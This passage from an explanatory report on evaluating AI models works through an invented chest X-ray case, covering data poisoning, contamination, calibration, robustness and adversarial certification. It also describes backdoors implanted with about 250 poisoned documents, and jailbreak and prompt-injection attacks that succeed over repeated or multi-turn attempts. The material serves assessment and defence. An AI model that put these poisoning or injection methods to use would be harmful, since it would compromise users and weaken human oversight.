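In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that as few as 250 documents could implant a backdoor in a language model. According to the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, this held for models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Anthropic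 limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects in the study's own setup. The study does not show that 250 documents would be enough to implant a more harmful behaviour or to poison a much larger model, and it tested language models rather than X-ray software.

The finding nonetheless makes tampering hard to catch by sampling. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* puts the poisoned share at 0.00016% of the dataset. If the same share applies to the number of documents, a random sample of 300 would have about a one-in-2,000 chance of including even one. By the rule of three, an inspector would need to read about 1.9 million documents to have a 95% chance of meeting one, and would still have to recognise it. The number of poisoned documents stays about the same as the dataset grows, so the same 95% chance always requires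 reading about 1.2% of the documents.

Re-reading 300 labels worked for the hospitals because 3% were wrong. Random sampling measures common mistakes well but is nearly useless for finding a few deliberate ones. For those, the assessor has to rely more on controls, such as limits on which sources the developer accepts, records of who can add or change data, and fingerprints that reveal later alterations. Sackley argues in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance* that organisations have spent years on bias audits and model transparency while largely ignoring where their data comes from. The article is an opinion piece, but the arithmetic supports this part of its argument.

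Test data needs protection too, and a small test set is easy to corrupt. If someone changed the labels on ten of the 12 images that the software missed, its misses would fall to two. The hospitals can guard against this by recording a digital fingerprint (a hash) of the label file when the specialists finish labeling, and checking that it still matches before they score the software.

### When the training data is closed

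Developers of general-purpose models often don't release their training data. An assessor then can't trace the records, count the groups or re-read the labels. The assessor also can't easily tell whether the training data included the test questions, a form of leakage called contamination.

An assessor can still try to get the model to recite the test. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified with three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For every task, another model had 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the task description for at least some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given little more than the task's identification number. The questioning model could see the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used a further model to check the strongest cases for leaked answers.

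If a model recites a test item word for word, it has almost certainly seen that item during training. Failure to recite is much weaker evidence that it has not, since a model may have learned from a text without being able to repeat it. This method also does not measure how much contamination has raised the score. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but did not quantify the gain.

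Defective questions can help here. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced the setting. Assessors could plant a few such questions, with answers marked correct that nobody could work out from the question.

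Testing the model on new questions is probably the most useful check. If a model does much worse on unpublished questions than on public ones of the same difficulty, contamination is a likely explanation, although matching the difficulty takes care. OpenAI recommends that experts write tests privately, but concedes that this takes a lot of resources. An assessor can also ask what the developer did to keep known tests out of the training data. Some benchmark files contain a distinctive marker, called a canary string, so that developers can find the files and remove them. The assessor has to trust the developer's answer unless the developer shares its records.

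A company that builds on someone else's model may know no more about the training data than its customers do. After hearing from practitioners, Owotogbe and colleagues added a requirement on external components and supply-chain dependencies to their original 43. The company can still show an assessor the data it added, such as examples it used for further training or documents the model uses when answering.

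None of these outside checks can rule out poisoning. The assessor can search the finished model for hidden behaviour, but usually without knowing what would trigger it.

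## Assessing the model's accuracy and its behaviour under changed conditions

Once the hospitals have checked their labels and removed any patients who also appear in the vendor's training data, they can run the software on the test set. In the invented example, it misses 12 of the 400 collapsed lungs, or 3%.

The hospitals' 5% limit applies to the one-sided 95% bound, which the assessor calculates by the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule. If the true miss rate were 4.8%, the software would miss 12 or fewer about one time in twenty. That makes the bound about 4.8%, so the software passes.

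A two-sided 95% interval splits the 5% between its two ends, leaving 2.5% for the upper one. With 12 misses, the interval runs from about 1.6% to 5.2%, so its upper end is over the limit. Both methods are respectable, but after seeing the result, the vendor would prefer the one-sided bound and a cautious buyer the two-sided interval. The hospitals avoided this argument by writing the one-sided bound into their claim. The software still passed narrowly and would have failed with 13 misses.

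### Errors by type

Vendors often quote accuracy, the share of all images that the software reads correctly. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial product on 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria, using CT scans to confirm what each X-ray showed. Its accuracy for collapsed lung was 98%, calculated from these counts.

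| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung visible on the X-ray | 19 | 2 |
| No collapsed lung visible | 21 | 898 |

Software that never flagged anyone would have been 97.8% accurate, slightly better than the real product, because so few patients had a collapsed lung. Counting missed cases and false flags separately is more useful. The product found 19 of 21 collapsed lungs, and more than half of its flags were wrong. With only 21 cases, the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from 3% to 29%, so the result could not support the hospitals' 5% claim, even though overall accuracy was about 98%.

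The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who do not have the condition, can mislead in the same way. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, includes an emergency department where this figure was 99.7% for collapsed lung. The software found three of the four cases among 346 X-rays, but the figure would still have been 98.8% if it had flagged nobody.

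Two products can also have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, compared commercial products from two makers, labelled vendor A and vendor B, on 1,707 X-rays at a Turkish hospital. The products were equally accurate at detecting fluid around the lung. Counted by patient, vendor A's product caught 91.3% of cases and vendor B's caught 60.5%, but vendor B's raised fewer false alarms. An emergency department would probably want vendor A's product, while a clinic whose patients are mostly healthy might prefer vendor B's.

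An error rate also depends on what counts as a case. Both studies counted only abnormalities that radiologists could find on the X-ray once they had seen the CT scan. This is fair to the software, which cannot detect what the X-ray does not show. But Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues left out six of 26 collapsed lungs because they contained so little air. Vendor B's product found 85% of the remaining 20. If the six had counted as misses, the figure would have been 65%. A buyer comparing published miss rates needs to check how each study treated such cases.

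### Errors by subgroup

Of the hospitals' 400 images of collapsed lungs, 60 came from portable machines, which staff wheel to patients too ill to go to the X-ray room. The software misses five of these 60, or 8.3%, with a two-sided 95% interval of about 3% to 18%. It misses seven of the other 340, or 2.1%. The overall pass therefore depends mostly on the software's results on images from fixed machines.

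The result does not show that the software is safe to use with portable machines or that it breaks the 5% limit, because the interval includes rates above and below 5%. With 60 cases, only a perfect score would have met the hospitals' criterion. The hospitals could run a new test on 208 portable images, which the software would pass with up to five misses, or exclude portable machines from the claim.

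The difference might also be luck. If the software were equally good on both kinds of machine, there would be about a 2% chance that five or more of the 12 misses would fall among the 60 portable images. That is fairly strong evidence of a real difference if the hospitals had decided beforehand to compare portable and fixed machines. If they had instead searched ten unrelated subgroups for the worst one, they would find a gap this large by chance about one time in five. An assessor should name the important subgroups in advance and ensure each has enough cases.

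Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues found that vendor B's product caught 72.3% of fluid collections on standard X-rays but only 44.7% on portable ones. Vendor A's product caught 85.6% on standard X-rays and 82.6% on portable ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Vendor B's product was nevertheless more accurate on standard images, while vendor A's was more accurate on portable ones, so a hospital that bought on overall accuracy could easily choose the wrong product for its intensive care unit. The researchers advise hospitals to consider their own mix of standard and portable images.

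A difference in accuracy between subgroups does not by itself show what caused it. Portable machines usually take X-rays from front to back, while standard X-rays are taken from back to front. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (2026) analysed 112,104 X-rays and found that, after adjustment for age and sex, the odds of consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) were about three times as high on front-to-back images. X-rays of sicker patients with several overlapping abnormalities may be harder to read whichever machine is used, so a model could be less accurate on portable X-rays even if the machine is not the cause.

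Researchers can isolate the effect of an imaging machine by giving the model images of the same specimen from several machines. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) scanned the same tissue slides on three devices and compared the cancer grades that each of three models assigned. Average agreement between scanners ranged from 0.905 to 0.956 across the models, where 1 is perfect, and most slides received the same grade every time. Hospitals cannot do this as easily with X-rays, because repeating one exposes the patient to more radiation.

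### Calibration

Many models attach a score to each answer, which developers may present as the probability that the answer is correct. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often the model is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it scores at 70% are correct. Calibration matters when people act on the score, for instance if a hospital alerts a doctor only when the score is at least 90%.

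The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The assessor sorts the predictions into groups, called bins, by their confidence. For each bin *k*, the assessor finds the gap between the share of correct predictions, *a*ₖ, and the average confidence, *c*ₖ. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, *n*ₖ, out of a total of *N*:

ECE = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ|

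*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives an example in which a model labels each of nine pictures as a cat, a dog or a toad. With five bins of equal width, the two lowest are empty and the other three give these figures.

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 | 0.0100 |
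| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 | 0.0278 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.0667 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of about 0.104. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the model is 87% confident and right only two times out of three. The formula doesn't record the direction of each gap, so an assessor who cares about overconfidence has to look at the bins as well as the total.

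The ECE also depends on how the assessor draws the bins. With ten bins instead of five, the same nine predictions give an ECE of about 0.18. One prediction has a confidence of exactly 0.70, on the border between two bins, and moving it to the higher bin raises the ECE to 0.24.

Nine predictions are an extreme case, but larger tests have the same weakness. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) includes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a standard set of exam questions. The model's ECE differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, because nearly all its stated confidence levels were a few round numbers such as 95 and 100. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), bins holding equal numbers of predictions gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width, and the best number of bins depended on the sample size. Anyone making a claim about calibration therefore needs to specify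 the bins before the test.

A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be useless. If one patient in a hundred has a collapsed lung, a model that assigns every patient a 1% probability of having one is perfectly calibrated but can't identify which patients are affected.

Testing calibration also requires the model's scores. Basar and colleagues had only the product's yes-or-no outputs, so they could not test its calibration or try a different cut-off. A buyer who wants to do either should ask for access to the scores before signing a contract.

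### What accuracy concealed in an emotion-recognition model

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes a model whose documented accuracy looked acceptable but whose confidence was close to the lowest possible. The model recognises emotions in faces for RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. Nobody was maintaining the original software, so the researchers rebuilt the model from its documentation. They assessed it with the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue, a detailed questionnaire from a German research organisation, then built and assessed an improved version.

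The rebuilt model chose the right one of four emotions 53.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. However, the researchers found that its average confidence was only about 27% and its entropy was 1.38. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. With four answers, it ranges from 0, when one answer gets all the probability, to about 1.39, when each gets 25%. The model therefore gave all four emotions almost equal probability even when it picked the right one, and the researchers judged it unreliable.

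The improved model had an accuracy of 68.2%, an average confidence of 78.7% and an entropy of 0.53. The researchers concluded that it met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness.

The study shows that a developer can publish a correct accuracy figure and still leave out important information about how the model behaves. The study is less convincing as evidence that the new model's confidence is reliable. The old model's accuracy was about 27 percentage points above its average confidence, while the new model's is about 10 points below. Overconfidence is usually more dangerous than underconfidence because it discourages people from checking. The researchers did not report ECE, but it cannot be smaller than the gap between overall accuracy and average confidence, so the new model's ECE is at least 0.10 if both averages come from the same images.

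The low confidence may also have come simply from the old model's training, which rewarded the right pattern of scores across the four emotions regardless of their size. Converting such scores into probabilities can produce almost any level of confidence, so rescaling them might have fixed much of the problem without a new model.

The two accuracy figures cannot be compared fairly either, because between the two assessments the researchers added a new source of images and halved the number of calm faces. They also assessed their own system and covered only two of the catalogue's six areas.

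The new model did poorly on some subgroups. It scored 45.6% on people aged 70 and over and 54.9% on blurred images, while the minimum for overall accuracy was 60%. The researchers accepted the result for older people because they are not the installation's main audience, and the result for blurred images because the operators can control blur. They say the age gap would need fixing before the model could be certified for other uses. A care home that bought the same software because of its 68.2% overall accuracy would find it much less accurate than expected.

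### Testing changed conditions

Blurred images are an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. A robustness test for natural changes like these, which involve no attacker, starts by identifying the changes that are likely in the intended use. For the X-ray software, these include underexposed images, patients lying at an angle, and an upgrade to a machine's image processing.

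The assessor has to test each condition separately because their effects can differ widely. *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection*, a study of eye photographs, measures performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Changes in brightness and contrast moved the average AUC by at most 0.012, and blur and heavy compression lowered it by 0.03 to 0.07, but sensor noise brought it down to 0.539 on one dataset. Averaging the results across conditions would hide the fact that the model is nearly useless on noisy images from that dataset.

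The next step is to set severity levels. A common set of simulated image changes has five. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) used the middle level because earlier work had found the lowest too weak and the highest too strong. That choice is reasonable for comparing models, but a safety claim needs levels tied to real use. The hospitals could measure the exposure of their own past X-rays and test up to the worst level that a radiologist would still accept. They should report results at each level, since *CNS-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for image classifiers, found that the ranking of models can change with severity and that a single average hides this.

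The assessor then compares the error rate under each condition with the rate on unaltered images. Reporting the increase only as a ratio can mislead. A model whose miss rate doubles from 2% to 4% is still far safer than one whose rate rises by half, from 20% to 30%. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) gives an example from estimating a spacecraft's orientation in photographs. Under harsh lighting, a fixed guess that ignored the photograph had an error only 7.3 times the model's error on simulated images. A model could therefore look fairly robust by this ratio while doing little better than the guess. The hospitals' 5% limit avoids this problem because it applies to the miss rate itself.

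### How well simulated changes predict real ones

A program can add simulated fog to thousands of images in an afternoon, while collecting data from real fog or a real faulty detector may take months. However, results from simulated changes may not fully carry over to real ones.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested models that label each part of a street scene, for example as road or pedestrian, for uses like self-driving cars. They compared each model's performance on 15 simulated changes with its performance on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The correlation was 0.759 overall, where 1 would mean that the simulated results predicted the real ones perfectly, but it varied widely between individual conditions.

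| Simulated change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Results on simulated frost predicted results in real fog better than results on simulated fog did. The researchers conclude from the overall correlation that simulated changes can reliably replace collecting real images, which goes too far for a safety assessment. A correlation shows whether models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other, so it can help a developer choose between models. But a safety claim would be about the error rate in real fog, which the correlation doesn't give.

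Testing on artificial images can also lead to the wrong choice of model. In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) compared real drone photographs with artificially generated ones. In a test of finding debris on roads, all four systems scored lower on the artificial images, but the same system came first on both sets. In a second test, finding vehicles and pedestrians, all four scored higher on the artificial images, and the system that came first on the real photographs came last on the artificial ones. Some of this reversal may be chance, because the four scores on the real photographs were close and the researchers did not calculate the uncertainty for this test. Either way, their advice to use artificial images alongside real ones, and to check for each task how well the results agree, is sensible.

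Simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. *Explainable fine-grained feature enhancement framework for strawberry diagnostic decision making*, a study of plant disease, tested models trained on ordinary photographs. They scored between 0.47 and 0.61 out of 1 on artificially overexposed images, but between 0.95 and 0.98 on photographs that really were overlit. Their calibration error was 0.27 to 0.45 on the artificial images and 0.03 to 0.07 on the real ones.

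The same researchers trained and tested a model on photographs so blurred that people could no longer see the structure of the diseased patches. Its score for one disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.975. The model was evidently using something else in the photographs, perhaps their overall colours. The small drop suggests that the model has not learned to recognise the disease, although an assessor who saw only the blur result might mistake it for a sign of robustness.

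### Data from new sites

Images from a hospital that played no part in development differ from the development data in many ways at once, some of which nobody would think to simulate. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on checking lung-scan software after installation, cites performance drops of up to 24% when researchers tested medical imaging models on outside data.

A test on simulated changes can be meaningless unless the assessor also checks the model's accuracy on unaltered data. *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026) reports a test of a brain-scan model on 52 patients from an outside dataset. On the unaltered scans, the model's AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. When the researchers simulated scans taken with less radiation, the AUC rose to between 0.64 and 0.75, so an assessor looking only for a drop in performance would have found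 none. The researchers warn that the rise shows how strongly the model reacts to the kind of image it receives, not a benefit of lower radiation.

Assessors should keep results from different sites separate. At the four hospitals that Basar and colleagues studied, the product found between 43% and 86% of consolidations. One hospital had only 14 cases, and differences that large could have arisen by chance. The share of the product's consolidation flags that were correct ranged from 7% to 72%, partly because the condition was about six times as common at some of the hospitals as at another. Radiologists could therefore reasonably trust these flags at one hospital but learn to ignore them at another.

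If another hospital joins the hypothetical group, the result of 12 misses in 400 may not apply there. The new hospital should test the same version of the software, with the same cut-off, on its own confirmed cases before anyone relies on the flags.

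## Assessing the model against deliberate attack

Unlike blur and sensor noise, an attacker deliberately targets a model's weak points. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an attacker can usually make an ordinary classifier get an image wrong with a change too small for a person to see. The hospitals have not tested for this. Their result of 12 misses in 400 is evidence about X-rays like those in the sample, none of which were designed to fool the software.

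### The threat model and robust accuracy

An assessor starts with a threat model, which sets out what the attacker knows and can do. For the invented X-ray software, the attacker might be someone on the hospital network who has a copy of the model and can alter images before the software reads them. The attacker wants to hide collapsed lungs, but has to keep the changes small so radiologists don't notice them.

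The assessor has to define a "small" change to an image numerically. One common measure is calculated by squaring the change in each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root. If black is 0 and white is 1, a limit of 1 on this measure lets the attacker turn one pixel from black to white, or change 100 pixels by 0.1 each.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly both unaltered and after any change the threat model allows. When the limit on the size of the change is zero, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. It stays the same or falls as the limit rises, so a robust accuracy figure means little without the limit used.

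Not every product needs this kind of test. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) describes protection against attack as crucial for self-driving cars but not necessarily relevant to an epidemiologist's forecasts. It also notes that the EU AI Act requires robustness without giving metrics or thresholds, which leaves much of the choice to developers. The hospitals might reasonably decide that an intruder who can alter X-rays could do more harm by deleting them, and spend their money on securing the network. A company whose AI assistant reads emails from strangers has to take attacks on the model more seriously.

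### Failed attacks and certificates

An attack that succeeds on an image shows that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed attack may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was too weak. Testing by attack therefore gives an optimistic estimate of robust accuracy, which a better attacker could lower.

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change within the limit alters the model's output for a given image. Most methods are conservative and sometimes fail to certify an image even though no harmful change exists. The share of images that are both correctly classified and certified is therefore a guaranteed minimum for robust accuracy, and the true value lies between that share and the accuracy measured under attack.

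Suppose the vendor offers the hospitals a hardened version of the software, which flags 380 of the 400 collapsed lungs when it is not under attack. Attacks make it miss 100 of those 380, and certificates cover 200 of the other 280. The software's true detection rate under attack on this test set is therefore between 50% and 70%. A stronger attack could lower the 70% figure, and a better proof could raise the 50% figure.

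Exact methods either find a harmful change or prove that none exists. But Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had worked on more than moderately sized networks. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the international standard on assessing neural networks with formal methods, including such proofs. Tamponi and colleagues write that Part 1 of the series gives only an overview of assessment methods, and they expect a planned Part 3 to add tests and metrics.

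### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues' own method, randomized smoothing, works with a network of any size. It puts a voting procedure around the original model:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the original model on each copy and count its answers as votes. The most common answer becomes the smoothed model's answer.
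3. From the votes, calculate a lower confidence bound, *p*, on the probability that the original model gives this answer to a noisy copy.
4. If *p* is above one half, calculate the certified radius:

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, that has a share *p* of the area to its left. For *p* = 0.99, it is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5, the radius is about 1.16, so no change to the image smaller than 1.16 can alter the smoothed model's answer.

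The proof assumes the worst model that could have produced these votes. When an attacker alters the image, the noisy copies all shift with it, and some may cross a boundary beyond which the model gives a different answer. The winning answer loses votes fastest if that boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift. In that case, a change of size *d* reduces the winning answer's probability from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ), which stays above one half as long as *d* is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*). In the example, a change of size 1 would still leave the winning answer with at least 63% of the vote. For any other model with the same votes, the probability falls no further, so the proof does not depend on the network's internal structure.

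Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the likely winner and another 100,000 to estimate *p*, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. At that confidence, 99,100 votes out of 100,000 give a *p* of about 0.99. Even a unanimous vote does not prove that *p* is 1, just as 300 clean tests do not prove a failure rate of zero. With σ = 0.5, a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies certifies a radius of about 1.23, and a unanimous vote of 100,000 raises it only to about 1.91.

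The method also reduces accuracy, because the noise that allows larger radii hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues report these results on ImageNet, using the best noise level they found for each radius.

| Radius | Correct on unaltered photographs | Correct and certified | Noise (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

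The smoothed model was right on 57% of photographs and provably stayed right on 37% under any attack within a radius of 1. For the other 20% that it got right, the certificate does not establish whether such an attack would succeed.

### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate covers only small changes, as measured by the chosen distance. If an attacker spread a change of 1.16 evenly over an X-ray of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, each pixel would move by less than a third of one grey level out of 255. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate more noise, which allows larger radii. Still, rotating the X-ray by a few degrees changes so many pixels that it would probably fall far outside the limit. Tampering with the training data requires a separate guarantee, and *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) adapts the method to cover altered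 training labels.

A certified answer can also be wrong. If the smoothed software misses a collapsed lung, the certificate only guarantees that it will still miss it after any small change to the image. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model, so the hospitals would have no guarantee if the vendor certified that version and then installed the original because it runs faster.

An attacker might do harm just by making the procedure decline to answer, which it does when the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could often force this. On ordinary photographs, one of their models declined 12% of the time with 100 noisy copies of each image and 1% with 10,000. The hospitals would have to send every X-ray that got no answer straight to a radiologist, so an attacker could flood the urgent queue.

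### How published defences failed re-testing

Most defences have no certificate, and many that looked strong in their inventors' tests failed when other researchers attacked them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all of which had been presented as able to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers' new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly, under the threat models that the defences' inventors had chosen.

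A gradient shows how the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and the usual attacks follow it towards a wrong answer. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing the inputs that fool the model. The usual attacks then fail, and the defence's designers may mistake this for robustness.

*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes black-box attacks succeeding where white-box attacks fail as a strong sign of gradient obfuscation. An attacker who can see inside the model should do at least as well as one who cannot, so the white-box attack was probably poor. Researchers came to treat a list of five such signs as a sufficient test, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that a defence can pass the whole list and still obfuscate its gradients.

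Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, made re-testing more routine by combining four attacks that need no tuning into a standard set. They ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. The set makes it harder for inventors to pass their own defences with weak tests, but it is not designed around any particular defence, so a good result is still an optimistic estimate of robustness.

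Progress since then has been slow, even on small pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of about 74% on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255. Ordinary accuracy was close to 100%. The researchers predicted that larger models and more data would raise robust accuracy to no more than about 90%.

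In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence, also defeated most of the 12 language-model defences they tested.

### Why the number of attempts matters

An attacker can send a language model almost any text, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a change in wording is small or large. Testers therefore usually report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the model to break its rules. The attacker may be the user (a jailbreak) or someone who hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model reads while doing a task for somebody else (an indirect prompt injection).

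Attackers can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A vendor could truthfully advertise this model as resisting 99% of attacks, even though an attacker who tried repeatedly would have nearly a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are seldom independent, so testers have to measure the success rate over many attempts rather than calculate it from the rate for one. Suppose a model always fails in one scenario out of 100 and never fails in the others. An attacker then succeeds in 1% of scenarios, whether they make one attempt at each or 100. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the 63% expected from 100 independent attempts with a 1% chance each.

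The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports results from a benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. If the attempts had been independent, the rate for 15 would have been about 3%. Attackers succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0% of cases with 15 attempts. The benchmark contained 1,130 attacks but only 28 scenarios, so it provides far fewer independent tests than the number of attacks suggests.

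The choice of attacks can matter even more. In a 2025 contest sponsored by the UK's AI Security Institute, Gray Swan counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, or about 3.4%. But someone planning a real attack would start with the attacks that work, and The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that a selected set of attacks from the contest succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time with one query and close to 100% after ten.

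A later contest tested whether attackers could take control of a model without the user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants made over 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that at least one attack succeeded against every model. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the research paper (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which would be more worrying if it had found their companies' models secure.

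Attackers can also build up to a request over several messages. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests of 15 models by Cisco, which sells security products. The results for four of the models show how much the kind of attack mattered.

| Model | Single-message success rate | Multi-message success rate |
|---|---|---|
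| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Nova Micro looks much worse than Grok on single messages and much better on conversations. The first two models also swap order, but Cisco ran only about 97 conversations per model on average, so that difference could be due to chance. Settings also mattered, as turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut its multi-message rate to 43.5%. The models are no longer the newest, but the tests are still good evidence that single-message testing cannot replace testing with conversations.

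### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

In December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on leading models. It covers 17 benchmarks and includes reports on 78 models. The company's researchers write the tests, run them on new releases and publish every result. They keep the test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the items for faults like those OpenAI found in coding benchmarks.

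Models differ widely in how well they resist hidden instructions. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, gives the share of cases in which at least one of 15 attacks compromised the model. This share ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* relays the same figures and adds that models with openly available weights were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. If the 15 attempts were independent, the lowest and highest rates would mean success rates of about 0.16% and 17% per attempt.

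Gray Swan collects attacks through the Arena, a series of public contests in which people try to break anonymous models for prizes. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% broke a model. The rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron. Only 1,179 participants broke any model, so the average over all messages probably understates what a skilled attacker could achieve.

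People in the Arena adapt their attacks to the model they are attacking, but the benchmark behind Claude Opus 5's figures apparently reused a fixed set of attacks. If the tracker's current version does the same, its figures are optimistic for new models, because nobody has adapted the attacks to them. Andy Zou of Gray Swan himself argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security.

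Gray Swan (2026) states that it pays for its public evaluations itself, has full control over the findings and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. It also runs private evaluations for AI developers. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance among the developers that use its services. Forbes adds that the company sells software that blocks harmful outputs, and that its co-founder Zico Kolter, who also helped develop randomized smoothing, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, leading AI labs co-funded the Arena's prize money in October 2026. Developers therefore help pay for the contests that supply the attacks, even if they do not pay for the tracker.

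A company that sells protection gains when models look vulnerable, but it also has reasons not to embarrass its largest customers. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks and its model came last, so the hidden-instruction results do not obviously favour a partner. On 2 December, however, the tracker added a result for Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", apparently a version with Gray Swan's protection. A buyer should treat any improvement in that result as a vendor's claim about its own product.

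### Reading a robustness figure

Suppose the X-ray vendor's brochure describes the software as "90% robust to adversarial attack". The hospitals would need to ask about five things before giving this figure any weight.

| Item | What to ask | A reason to discount the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | What could the attacker see and change, and by how much? Did the test cover the model alone or with its safeguards? | The attacker could not see inside the model, but anyone can download a copy |
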